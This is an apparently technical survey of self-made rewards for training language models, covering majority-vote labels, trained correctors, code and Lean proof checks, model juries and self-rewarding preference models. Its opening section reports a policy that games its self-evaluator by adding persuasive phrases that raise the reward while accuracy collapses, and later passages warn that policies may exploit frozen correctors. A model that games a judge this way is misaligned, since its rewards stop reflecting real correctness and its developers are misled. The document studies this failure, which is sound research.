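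Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested how few gold answers can keep training from collapsing. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K problems and used the same model, with its current weights, to judge each solution. The reward was the log-probability the model assigned to "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, nearly as fast as with gold labels.

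When training continued, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to write text that made "Yes" more probable, such as repeating its final answer or adding that no other conclusion was logical. Averaging the scores of four evaluators (the policy itself and three frozen models from other developers) made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the policy found phrasing that most of the evaluators accepted.

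Rentschler and Roberts then put the correct answer into the evaluator's prompt for a fraction of the training questions. Accuracy stayed stable at 10 percent and fell only slightly at 1 percent, or about 75 of GSM8K's training problems.

They suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's notion of correctness. Error coherence may also explain why so few labelled questions were enough. A persuasive phrase raises the reward on every question, but it should work less well when the evaluator is given the right answer. Training on the labelled questions therefore discourages the phrase, and the policy stops using it on other questions too. But known answers to other questions don't reveal an isolated error, such as the answer 12 on question A. GSM8K was also easy for this model, which probably had few wrong majorities left by the end.

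### A corrector trained on labelled errors

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRUER*, use known answers to train a separate model, the corrector, which then checks the votes on other questions. The corrector reads a question and one solution, writes a short justification and gives a score $s$ from 0 to 9. If $c$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, the corrector's own training reward is

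$$1-2\left(\frac{s}{9}-c\right)^2,$$

minus 0.1 if the justification contradicts the score.

Most solutions in such a training set are either correct and in the majority or wrong and in the minority, so a corrector could do well just by detecting agreement. Shen and colleagues therefore give more weight to the other two kinds. These are the figures for one corrector, trained on solutions to MATH problems:

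| Solutions | Number | Training weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, majority answer | 1,621 | 0.28 |
| Wrong, majority answer | 440 | 3.11 |
| Correct, minority answer | 153 | 8.94 |
| Wrong, minority answer | 1,434 | 0.32 |

A corrector that accepted exactly the majority answers would be right on 84 percent of these solutions, but they would carry only 25 percent of the total weight.

After this training, Shen and colleagues freeze the corrector and use it to choose the label for each new question:

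1. The corrector scores one solution that ends in the most common answer. If the score is at least 5, that answer becomes the label.
2. If the score is lower, the corrector scores a solution that ends in the second most common answer and applies the same threshold.
3. If it accepts neither, every sample gets a reward of zero, and the question contributes nothing to the update apart from the KL penalty.

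On question A, a good corrector would reject the answer 12 and accept 15 after checking it. If it rejected both answers, the policy would at least not learn to repeat 12.

In all nine combinations of policy, corrector and dataset, the policy reached higher final accuracy with the corrector than with plain votes. The gain was under one point for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, where votes already came close to gold labels. It was larger for Qwen3-1.7B on 40 problems from AMC 2023, where accuracy averaged over three training seeds was 55.4 percent with votes, 60.0 percent with the corrector and 64.7 percent with gold labels. That corrector was trained on only 20 labelled problems from a later AMC contest, with ten more used for calibration.

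Training the corrector reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 52 to 18 percent on solutions from a vote-trained policy. With an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter corrector, the policy scored 19.0 percent on the 2024 AIME problems, slightly below the 20.2 percent it scored with plain votes. With a trained corrector of the same size, it scored 21.5 percent. A trained 4-billion-parameter corrector raised the score to 24.8 percent, so some of the benefit probably comes from using a corrector that is stronger than the policy.

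Correction also introduces errors. When Shen and colleagues scored the same 92,160 responses with and without the corrector, it removed 73 percent of the rewards for wrong answers but left more correct answers unrewarded. Total errors fell from 5,100 to 3,365. With the corrector running on a separate processor, each update took about 24 percent longer, excluding the time spent training the corrector.

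As with any frozen reward model, the policy may eventually learn to exploit the corrector. Shen and colleagues ran at most 240 updates and tested each policy on the questions it had trained on, so it is still unknown how well the corrector works over longer training.

### Running code

Some errors are easier to catch by recomputing the answer. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a language model turns each solution into a short Python program, which an interpreter runs. If the program's output matches the solution's final answer, the solution gets $\omega$ votes instead of one. The answer with the most votes becomes the label for GRPO.

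An answer's total vote is proportional to its share of the samples times $1+(\omega-1)v$, where $v$ is the fraction of its solutions that pass the check. Suppose that on question A, 10 percent of the solutions ending in 12 pass, as do 60 percent of those ending in 15. With $\omega=5$, the totals are

$$0.6\,(1+4\times0.1)=0.84 \quad\text{for 12},\qquad 0.3\,(1+4\times0.6)=1.02\quad\text{for 15},$$

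so the correct answer wins even though the check is unreliable.

The extra votes improved on plain voting in all 15 combinations of five small models and three mathematics benchmarks. The largest relative gain was for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the 2024 AIME, where accuracy rose from 15.8 to 20.8 percent. The 1.5-billion-parameter verifier judged only 73 percent of this model's solutions correctly, which may be why discarding all unverified solutions worked less well than giving verified ones extra votes. With the same verifier but no code execution, the model's AIME accuracy was 18.3 percent.

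The verifier solved only 1.7 percent of the AIME problems on its own, so it can't have helped much by supplying answers. When the policy wrote the checking code for its own solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached only 16.7 percent, but two other models did almost as well as with the separate verifier. Letting the policy use tools while solving the problems, and then training it on ordinary votes, gave worse results than plain voting.

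The method also worked on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, using a constraint solver instead of Python. Accuracy rose from 52.1 to 78.5 percent, whereas training on votes lowered it to 48.6 percent. With 64 samples per question, verification used 61 percent more tokens than plain voting and took about a quarter longer.

Because the program follows the solution's own reasoning, it catches calculation errors better than misreadings of the question. If the policy misreads question A, a faithful program will compute the answer to the misread version and confirm 12. A very weak verifier can also make the labels worse. When a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote the code, the labels became less stable than ordinary votes.

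### Requiring a proof

A formal proof is stronger evidence than a matching calculation. In *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the vote only proposes an answer, and a proof in the programming language Lean decides whether that answer earns a reward. The check has three stages, each with its own 32-billion-parameter language model:

1. A translator writes up to eight Lean statements expressing that the proposed answer is correct.
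2. A consistency checker selects one that matches the original question.
3. A prover makes up to 16 attempts at a proof, which Lean accepts or rejects.

If Lean accepts a proof of the proposed answer, samples with that answer get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. If the search finds no proof, the reward is harder to set, because the answer may be wrong or the system may have failed to prove a correct one. Giving every sample zero would avoid rewarding an error, but the question would contribute nothing to the update.

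Chen and colleagues instead reward the answers that lost the vote according to how much support they have among themselves. Let $\alpha$ be the majority answer's share of the samples. For each sample $i$ outside the majority, let $z_i$ be the share of the other non-majority samples that agree with it, and let $\bar z$ be the average of these values. The fallback reward is

$$r_i=\begin{cases}\alpha(z_i-\bar z)+c\alpha^2 & \text{outside the majority}\\ -c\alpha+c\alpha^2 & \text{in the majority,}\end{cases}$$

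with $c=0.01$ in the experiments. The rewards always add up to zero. For ten samples in the proportions of question A, they are as follows.

| Answer | Samples | Fallback reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 6 | −0.002 | −0.02 |
| 15 (correct) | 3 | +0.104 | +0.95 |
| Something else (wrong) | 1 | −0.296 | −2.70 |

The policy moves toward 15, while 12 receives almost no direct penalty. In effect, the fallback is another vote among the remaining answers, and it helps here because the correct answer is the runner-up.

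The fallback can also do damage when the majority is right. Suppose seven of ten samples on question B are correct, the prover fails, and the three wrong answers are either all the same or all different. The fallback rewards are then tiny, but GRPO divides them by their standard deviation, which is just as small. Correct samples get an advantage of −0.65 and wrong ones get +1.53, exactly the opposite of what gold labels would give. The size of $c$ doesn't affect this.

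On the training set, the check accepted 88.0 percent of correct answers, and 84.5 percent of the answers it accepted were correct. Lean doesn't accept invalid proofs, so the errors come mainly from statements that don't express the original question correctly. At the start of one run with Qwen2.5-7B, rewarding every majority answer would have meant rewarding a wrong answer on 49 percent of the questions. The check accepted 53 percent of the majority answers, so if 84.5 percent of those were correct, it would have rewarded a wrong answer on about 8 percent of the questions.

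The next table shows average scores (in percent) on nine benchmarks for mathematics, code and general tasks.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Proof check, JURY-RL fallback | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Proof check, zero reward without a proof | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proof check, majority rewarded without a proof | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
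| Majority vote, no proof check | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that rewarding unproved majorities speeds up collapse. But the last two rows describe the same reward, since both credit the majority answer whether or not a proof exists, yet their scores differ by 4.4 points for one model and 7.3 for another. Unless the implementations differed in some unreported way, chance differences between runs can be larger than the JURY-RL fallback's advantage over zero reward, which was 0.7 to 1.9 points.

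It is also unclear whether JURY-RL outperforms gold labels in mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B's individual scores on the five mathematics benchmarks average 46.9 percent with JURY-RL and 48.4 percent with gold labels, but JURY-RL is ahead in the paper's summary.

Checking a batch of 128 new answers added about 200 seconds to a 100-second training step. The system stores earlier results, so checking takes less time as the policy repeats its answers. The translator must also produce a valid Lean statement, which it did for 97 percent of the problems in one collection of formalised mathematics but only 67 percent of the 2025 AIME problems.

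### Asking other models

Other models can supply labels by solving the same questions. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, takes one answer from each of several independently trained models and uses the most common answer. On OlympiadBench, this method reached 72.6 percent accuracy when choosing among 12 solutions, compared with 65.4 percent for the generator's own vote and 62.2 percent when the generator scored its own solutions.

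Liu also used the panel's answers as training labels. The policy generated eight solutions to each of 6,000 GSM8K problems, and Liu fine-tuned it on up to two matching solutions per problem. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Source of labels | 1.5B policy, MATH-500 | 1.5B policy, GSM8K | 7B policy, MATH-500 | 7B policy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own majority | +1.5 | −2.3 | +9.0 | +3.7 |
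| Other models' consensus | +4.5 | −1.3 | +8.5 | +5.7 |
| Gold labels | +5.5 | +0.3 | +10.5 | +1.7 |

For the 1.5B policy, the panel's labels produced most of the MATH-500 gain that gold labels did. At 7B, the panel's advantage over self-voting on MATH-500 disappeared, although the paper's text describes the panel as equal or better on every benchmark. Liu attributes this to a stronger policy's own answers already being good labels. It may instead reflect model size, since two of the three other models had 7 billion parameters, far more than the 1.5B policy but no more than the 7B one. Liu ran each condition once, so the half-point difference at 7B may also be due to chance. The experiment used fine-tuning on selected solutions, so it doesn't show whether these labels would prevent collapse in long reinforcement learning runs.

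Unlike the four evaluators that Rentschler and Roberts's policy learned to exploit, the models in Liu's panel never see the policy's solutions, so the wording of those solutions cannot affect the panel's answers. A developer can also collect the panel's answers once and reuse them throughout training.

The panel fails when its members share a misconception. In Liu's simplest formula, the chance that all $M$ models give the same wrong answer is

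$$s^M\,\mathbb E\big[(1-p)^M\big],$$

where $p$ is a model's chance of answering a question correctly, which varies by question, and $s$ is the chance that a wrong answer is the one the models have in common. For four models with $p=0.4$ and $s=0.8$, this happens on 5 percent of questions. With $s=0.3$, it happens on 0.1 percent.

In the experiments, four models gave the same wrong answer to 0.4 percent of MATH-500 questions, 3.0 percent of GPQA questions and 14.3 percent of questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge. Liu examined the six GPQA cases and found that two were grading errors. In one of the others, all four models gave an energy per mole when the reference answer was per gram, and adding more models that made the same mistake wouldn't have helped.

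### Learning from reference solutions

A worked solution can show a verifier where an attempt went wrong. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026), one model plays two roles. The teacher sees the reference solution when it criticises an attempt, and the student doesn't. The student writes its own criticism, and training brings its word probabilities closer to the teacher's:

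$$\mathcal L = D\big(V_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid x,y)\,\|\,V_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,y,y^*)\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{verdict}}.$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the attempt and $y^*$ the reference solution. $D$ measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities, and the last term trains the student to give the right verdict.

Wu and Raghunathan used the student as the verifier in a loop where Qwen3-8B solves a problem, the verifier accepts or criticises the solution, and Qwen3-8B revises it, for up to 20 rounds. On mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B had originally solved at least once but less than 20 percent of the time, final accuracy was 27.4 percent with the trained verifier and 20.6 percent with an untrained one. On science questions that it had never solved in the initial test, accuracy was 21.0 percent with the trained verifier and 2.1 percent with the untrained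 one. Training on verdicts alone helped only slightly, and fine-tuning on the teacher's criticisms didn't help.

They also replaced the verifier's verdicts with perfect ones to test whether the criticisms helped by themselves. On the same group of mathematics problems, an untrained verifier's criticisms raised accuracy by 5.2 points over just saying that the solution seemed wrong, and the trained verifier's criticisms raised it by another 3.2 points.

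Training the generator inside this loop raised its accuracy on the first attempt, before any criticism, from 36.7 to 47.7 percent on those problems, while more ordinary reinforcement learning brought no gain. Most of this improvement didn't depend on the reference-trained verifier. Across all the mathematics problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7 to 31.2 percent with that verifier and to 29.8 percent when the generator criticised itself. The reward in both cases came from gold answers, so these experiments don't show how well the trained verifier would work as the reward.

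Since the student and teacher are the same model, the method helps most with errors that the model can recognise when given a solution. The student has no reference when it judges new questions, so it may still miss errors that involve facts it hasn't learned.

### Checking the verifier's criticisms

A verifier rewarded only for its verdicts can reject a wrong solution for an invented reason. On question A, it might correctly reject 12 but cite an error in a line of arithmetic that is correct. DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematical reasoning system from the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025), adds a meta-verifier, a separate model that grades the verifier's criticisms. According to Wu and Raghunathan, DeepSeek trained the meta-verifier on human feedback and made its grade part of the verifier's reward. The invented error on question A would then lower the verifier's reward, even though the verdict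 was right.

Wu and Raghunathan tried this approach on Qwen3-8B and found little effect. They had no access to DeepSeek's meta-verifier and used GPT-5.2 instead, so their result is weak evidence about the original system. The method takes more human work than grading verdicts, because people have to judge whether each criticism is justified. It also can't catch mistakes that both the verifier and meta-verifier miss.

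### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What it needs | Errors it can catch | Errors it may share with the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold answers for 1 to 10 percent of questions | A few known answers | Tricks that work on many questions | Isolated wrong majorities on other questions |
| Trained corrector | Tens of labelled questions or more, and a second model | Wrong majorities like those in its training set | Unfamiliar errors that look plausible |
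| Code execution | Answers that a program can compute | Slips in calculation | Misread questions |
| Proof check | Questions that translate into Lean, and large supporting models | Answers that contradict the formal statement | Misreadings that the translator repeats |
| Other models' answers | Several capable models and comparable answers | Errors peculiar to one model | Common misconceptions and conventions |
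| Reference-trained verifier | Worked solutions and gold answers | Flaws that the model can recognise after seeing a solution | Gaps in its knowledge |
| Check on criticisms | Human judgements of criticisms | Invented faults | Mistakes that both models overlook |

A developer can start by reading a few dozen questions where the generator's majority answer is wrong to see why it fails. If most errors are calculation slips, code execution is an easy solution. If the generator misreads questions or lacks facts, answers from other capable models are likely to help more. Proof checking makes sense when a wrong reward would do serious harm and the questions translate well into Lean.

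For long training runs, it also matters whether the policy's wording can influence the check. A corrector or judge reads the policy's solution and may overrate certain phrases, and the cross-model probe described earlier has the same weakness. Other models' independent answers don't depend on the policy's text. A proof check uses only the final answer, so the policy can't gain from more persuasive reasoning.

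Known answers are useful with any of these methods, but the developer should divide them into two sets. One can be used to train a corrector or anchor an evaluator, and the other should be kept out of training so the developer can still use it to detect a collapse. A developer with too few known answers for both should keep them for testing and rely on methods that use only the generator's samples. Those methods can limit the damage from wrong majority answers, but they can't identify which ones are wrong.

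## Reducing the bias without outside labels

On an invented question C, the generator gives the correct answer in 60 percent of samples and one particular wrong answer in 30 percent. The vote counts are the same as on question A, where the majority is wrong, so a rule that uses only the counts can't reject the wrong majority on A without also rejecting the correct one on C. Training on the votes doesn't separate the two cases either. *Co-RL* (2026) proves that when a question has two possible answers, vote updates on average favour whichever is already more probable.

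Developers who have only the generator's samples therefore need some signal besides how often each answer occurs. They can ask the generator to judge the reasoning, measure its uncertainty, track how the vote changes over time or reword the question. Such a signal helps only if it fails on different questions than the vote does. *MS-TTRL* (2026) points out that most methods of this kind still rely mainly on answer frequency.

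### One model as generator and verifier

*CoVerRL* uses the generator's judgement of the reasoning. One model plays both roles, and each role supplies training signals for the other. For each question, the procedure is as follows:

1. The model writes 32 solutions, and the most common answer becomes the draft label.
2. As verifier, the model checks up to eight of the solutions that reach this answer. Unless more than half of its verdicts are positive, the algorithm drops the question.
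3. If the question survives, the model gives an equal number of verdicts on the least common answer.
4. Whenever the model has rejected a solution, it reads its own criticism and writes six revised solutions.
5. GRPO rewards solutions and revisions that end in the draft label. It also rewards the verifier for accepting the majority answer and rejecting the least common one.

On most questions the majority answer is correct and the least common one is wrong, so the verifier can learn to recognise sound reasoning. A better verifier should then remove more wrong labels, which should improve the generator.

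The equal numbers in step 3 seem to matter. When the researchers combined vote labels with an existing check-and-revise method that lacked this balance and used a different training algorithm, the verifier ended up rejecting almost everything, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. The verifier also needs to reason before giving its verdict. Without that reasoning, its responses shrank from over 500 tokens to almost none within 100 steps, and its verdicts were less accurate.

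The researchers trained three small models on the MATH training problems and averaged their accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks and GPQA-Diamond. After one round of checking and revision, the models scored 5.7, 5.9 and 4.7 points higher than models trained on plain votes. On the first attempt, the gains were 3.8, 3.2 and 2.7 points. The paper's results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base with parts of the method removed give these averages:

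| Training | First attempt (%) | After checking and revision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain majority vote | 33.1 | 33.0 |
| Plain vote, dropping questions with under 20% agreement | 35.2 | 35.0 |
| Full method | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Full method without the filter in step 2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Full method without training the verifier | 33.4 | 33.5 |
| Full method with the plain vote's clipping | 34.4 | 34.7 |

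Without the filter, the model keeps about two thirds of the final gain, so most of the improvement comes from learning to check and revise, and less from cleaner labels. Simply dropping questions with little agreement gives more than half of the first-attempt gain.

The last row concerns clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. The researchers allowed larger increases for their method than for plain voting, because plain voting collapsed with the looser limit. With the same limit for both, the final gain shrank from 5.7 to 1.7 points. The method can train under the looser limit, which is an advantage, but the headline comparison makes the filter look more effective than it is.

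Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, reran the method on four mathematics benchmarks. It beat plain voting by 3.5 points with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, close to the first-attempt gain of 3.2 points that *CoVerRL* reports for that model. With the stronger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B, the gains were only 1.0 and 0.4 points.

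### Does the verifier learn more than agreement?

Shen and colleagues object that the verifier's targets still come from the vote, so wrong majorities can distort what it learns. The training procedure supports this objection because it never rewards the verifier for rejecting a majority answer. If most verdicts on question A reject the majority answer, 12, the procedure drops the question from training. If most accept 12, training reinforces those verdicts and penalises those that reject it.

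With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the share of wrong cases that the filter removed rose from about 22 to nearly 50 percent during training, while it discarded about 5 percent of correct ones. A verifier that had learned only to follow agreement should have caught fewer wrong majorities as training continued. The paper refers to "samples", but the filter examines only majority answers, so these rates appear to describe questions whose majority answer was wrong or right.

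The verifiers also got better at judging solutions the models hadn't written. On the mathematics part of RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, the Llama model's score rose from 58.6 to 70.0. This suggests the verifier learned something about correctness from labels that were mostly right.

However, the filter still misses many errors. After 100 steps, it caught about 40 percent of the wrong cases in which more than 20 percent of samples agreed. That threshold is low, so these cases include both errors like 12 and errors with much weaker majorities. *CoVerRL* gives no separate rate for errors that nearly every sample repeats, where the objection matters most.

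The filter improves the labels moderately. If 75 percent of draft labels are right and the filter removes 5 percent of the right labels and 22 percent of the wrong ones, about 79 percent of the remaining labels are right. Removing 50 percent of the wrong labels instead of 22 raises that to 85 percent.

The verifier does worse on hard problems. On the 2024 AIME contest, the trained Qwen3 model judged its own solutions with 48.9 percent accuracy. Only 9.8 percent of its first attempts were correct, so it must have accepted roughly half of the wrong ones. Rejecting every solution would have given about 90 percent accuracy. Training still helped, since the untrained model accepted about nine in ten of its wrong solutions.

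One of the paper's examples shows why such errors get through. The generator makes a sign error in a geometry problem and gives an angle of 120 degrees, when the correct answer is 90. The verifier reworks the problem and repeats the sign error, then finds that the cosine it has calculated doesn't match that of 120 degrees. The check can catch a mistake in the last step, but it would have accepted a solution that made the same sign error but no later mistake.

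Even if the filter correctly rejects 12 on question A, the algorithm doesn't try 15 instead, so the policy can become more likely to answer 15 only through what it learns on other questions. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) has the model verify several leading answers and choose the label from among them, so it could choose 15. But Shen and colleagues note that this method trains its verifier on high-confidence majority answers, including wrong ones.

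### Giving doubtful votes less influence

Other methods keep the vote but learn less from it when it looks unreliable. Wang and colleagues pair solutions that reach the majority answer with solutions that don't, and train the policy to prefer the former. When agreement is low, their method, PC-Dr.DPO, gives most weight to pairs that the policy already ranks as the label says, which makes the update smaller. The weight of a pair is proportional to

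$$\nu^{1/(\beta\kappa)},$$

where $\nu$ is the policy's current probability of preferring the majority solution, $\kappa$ is the majority's share of the samples and $\beta$ is a constant. Take two pairs with $\nu=0.8$ and $\nu=0.4$, and let $\beta=1$. The second pair gets 32 percent of the weight if 90 percent of samples agree, but only 9 percent if 30 percent agree.

PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. It was better in 18 and tied in four, and in the other two every method collapsed. Its designers note that it addresses only sampling variation. It also stores a question's solutions once all samples agree, and returns to them if a later vote produces a different answer. This helps the policy retain correct answers, but it equally helps it retain wrong answers that all the samples agreed on.

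Weak majorities are particularly harmful under GRPO. If a share $f$ of the samples receives a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, each rewarded sample has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$. This advantage is 0.82 for the answer 12 on question A, but 3.0 for an answer that wins the vote with 10 percent of samples.

*What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents SCRL, a method that gives a positive label only when the leading answer has at least 37.5 percent of the samples and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. SCRL also penalises answers with under 12.5 percent of the samples if the model's uncertainty when generating them was average or higher. The policy can then learn to avoid unlikely answers even when no answer is clearly ahead. A rare correct answer can still be penalised if the model was uncertain when generating it.

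With 32 samples per question, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 34.7 percent accuracy with SCRL, compared with 33.1 percent with plain voting. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 7.7 points, but much of that came from one benchmark, Minerva, where plain voting broke down. Without Minerva, the gain was 2.8 points.

SCRL protects against sampling variation and against wrong answers that win with little support. It doesn't help with question A, where 12 has 60 percent of the samples and a 30-point lead. The answer 12 still gets a positive reward, so 15 becomes less probable even without a negative label.

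*CoRE* (2026) also takes into account how coherent and confident the solutions behind each answer are, so a smaller group of solutions can outweigh a larger one. This could correct a wrong majority if the model is more confident when it is right. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy rose by an average of 21.7 points over the untrained models, compared with 20.4 points with plain votes.

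### Watching the vote change

Lin and colleagues use the history of each vote. They followed problems that got worse during training or stayed wrong. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the correct answer won about 58 percent of the votes on these problems early in training and almost none in the final third. The winning answer changed often at first, then settled, and accuracy fell afterwards.

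Their method, TTRL-Guard, tracks how often the winner has changed over recent steps, which requires no labels. It makes three adjustments:

- While the winner keeps changing, the question counts for less in the update.
- During the same period, runner-up answers with at least a quarter of the samples earn a small reward.
- Once a contested vote has settled on a strong majority, training skips some updates on that question at random.

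Compared with plain voting, average accuracy rose from 24.1 to 29.2 percent for the Llama model, from 42.3 to 45.5 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 57.6 to 59.7 percent for Qwen3-4B. The share of problems on which the Llama model got worse during training fell from 60.2 to 28.0 percent.

TTRL-Guard can thus prevent some wrong majorities from taking over during training, if the correct answer still has substantial support. It helps little when the wrong answer has a clear lead from the start. On question A, 12 would win more than 99 percent of 64-sample majority votes, so the winner would almost never change and 15 would not earn the small reward. The method slightly reduces the influence of questions whose winner has never changed, but it does this whether the majority is right or wrong.

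### Voting across rephrased questions

*Co-rewarding* (Chen et al., 2025) targets errors that depend on a question's wording. The generator answers a question and a paraphrase of it, and the majority answer to each version becomes the label for the other. If the generator answers 12 to the original and 15 to the paraphrase, training rewards 15 on the original and 12 on the paraphrase. The two rewards partly oppose each other, which should slow the move toward either answer. If the generator wrongly answers 12 to both versions, training still reinforces the error.

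Rephrasing a question can expose a wrong majority answer if the wording caused the error, but not if the model makes the same mistake on the rephrased version. In *Co-rewarding*'s experiments, the accuracy of majority votes without rephrasing peaked early and then fell sharply, especially on harder questions, while votes across rephrased questions stayed accurate.

Wang and colleagues got much less favourable results when they trained models directly on test questions. Voting across rephrased questions did worse than plain voting in 23 of their 30 combinations of model and benchmark, and better in only two. The method may be more useful in long runs on large datasets, where plain voting is more likely to collapse.

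### When checking is easy

In the Countdown experiment by He and colleagues, the reward came from the model's own check of its arithmetic. A prompt gave the model its proposed expression, the available numbers and the target. The model had to check whether the expression was valid, used each number exactly once and reached the target. Its final verdict, "True" or "False", determined the reward.

The paper's description is ambiguous because it also mentions a program that scores expressions correctly. But training with gold rewards was a separate run, and the paper tracks how often the self-made reward agreed with the gold reward. The two would always have agreed if the program had supplied both.

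Both base models reached higher accuracy on new puzzles with this reward than with the trajectory-level entropy reward, which favours text to which the model assigns high probability. They improved even though the verdicts' agreement with gold rewards settled only somewhere above 50 percent.

Only the stricter of the two prompts worked for the smaller base model. It told the model to reject anything that wasn't an arithmetic expression and not to look for a solution of its own.

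Countdown suits this method because checking an answer is a different task from finding one. A solver has to search through combinations of 25, 8 and 4 to reach 68, but the model only has to subtract and multiply to check $(25-8)\times 4$. A mistake in the search doesn't lead to the same mistake in the check, and a wrong expression passes only if the model miscalculates its value as exactly 68 or overlooks a broken rule.

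Checking the geometry solution was harder because the model had to derive the direction vectors again and could repeat the sign error.

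## Self-made rewards for writing, advice and values, where no answer can be checked

Essays and advice have no final answer to extract, so developers can't count which answer occurs most often. They can still ask a model which of two responses is better. Because there are only two possible verdicts, they can sample the model's judgment several times and take the majority. As with votes over final answers, this reduces chance errors but not biases, such as a preference for longer essays. In mathematics, developers could use a few gold labels to check whether a preference is mistaken, but they can only compare a judgment of an essay with the opinions of other people and models.

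### Models that score their own responses

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write several responses to each prompt and score them out of 5 against written criteria. Training then made the highest-scoring response more probable relative to the lowest-scoring one. After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from about 10 to 20 percent, and its scores agreed slightly more often with human rankings. But its responses had more than doubled in length, and a language model judged the wins, so part of the gain may reflect the judge's bias toward long answers. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argued that this kind of training soon stops improving the model because it targets the responses and neglects the judging.

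Another approach trains a model's answers and judgements to agree with each other. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) asked a model a question, asked it whether its answer was right, and fine-tuned it only on cases where the two responses agreed. Agreement rose from 60 to 93 percent for a 30-billion-parameter model, but the accuracy of the judgements improved by only 6.3 percent across six tasks. A model can become more consistent either by correcting bad judgements or by learning to approve bad answers.

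Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, retrained the reward model instead of the generator. They trained a preference model on human comparisons. For each new prompt, the generator then wrote 64 responses, and the preference model picked the best and worst. The new reward model learned from equal numbers of these pairs and human comparisons. The table shows results for summaries of Reddit posts. For the win rate, a separate model trained on human preferences compared each response with an ordinary one from the generator.

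| Pairs added to the human comparisons | Agreement with human preferences (%) | Win rate of the best of 64 responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9 | 85.2 |
| Two samples, labelled by the preference model | 70.2 | 85.0 |
| Best sample and a random one | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| Best and worst samples | 72.5 | 90.4 |

The best and worst responses usually differ a lot, so the preference model is less likely to rank them wrongly. Pace and colleagues prove that if the model's probabilities are within $\epsilon$ of the true ones for every pair, the chance of a correct label approaches a value of at least $1-2\epsilon$ as the number of samples grows. This condition is hard to meet, because a larger search is more likely to find responses that the preference model badly overrates. They saw no resulting decline with up to 64 samples.

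When Pace and colleagues repeated the procedure with responses from the newly trained generator, the reward model's gain in agreement with human preferences shrank, but the quality of the best-of-64 responses kept rising. They explain that the human comparisons contain text the generator would rarely write, so accuracy on them matters less for choosing among its responses. Including human comparisons in every round probably also helped keep the reward model from drifting.

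### ConsistRM

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, replace the human labels with a model's own repeated judgements. Their reward model reads two responses, writes a critique and gives a verdict $y$, which is $-1$ if it prefers response 1 and $+1$ if it prefers response 2. Whenever a pair comes up in training, the model judges it eight times. The label is

$$\hat y = \text{sgn}\Big(\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} y_j + m\Big),$$

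where $m$ is the average of the labels that the pair received on earlier visits. A verdict earns 1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. If the sum is zero, every verdict earns 0. Verdicts that match the label can earn another 0.1 if their critiques are among the most similar in meaning to the other critiques of that pair. GRPO then trains the model on these rewards.

Suppose a pair's first label favoured response 2, so $m=1$. On the next visit, six of the eight verdicts favour response 1, so their average is −0.5. Adding $m$ gives +0.5, and the label still favours response 2. Under this rule, a first label can change only after a later visit in which all eight verdicts contradict it. Training makes four passes over the data, so most labels should stay as the model first set them.

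The table gives average accuracy (in percent) on five benchmarks of preference judgements.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on human labels | Trained on majority votes | ConsistRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.6 | 69.8 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9 | 72.5 | 71.7 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 75.6 | – | 76.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 57.2 | – | 58.8 |

ConsistRM beat training on human labels by 1.3 points on the larger Qwen model and 1.6 on Llama. Liang and colleagues still used human labels, though, to remove pairs that the model already judged correctly eight times out of eight. Part of the gain comes from making the model less sensitive to the order of the responses. This is a real improvement, because a judge that changes its verdict when the responses swap places must be wrong in one of the two orders. When Qwen3-4B had to be right in both orders on two benchmarks, it scored 61.3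 percent after training on human labels and 65.2 percent with ConsistRM.

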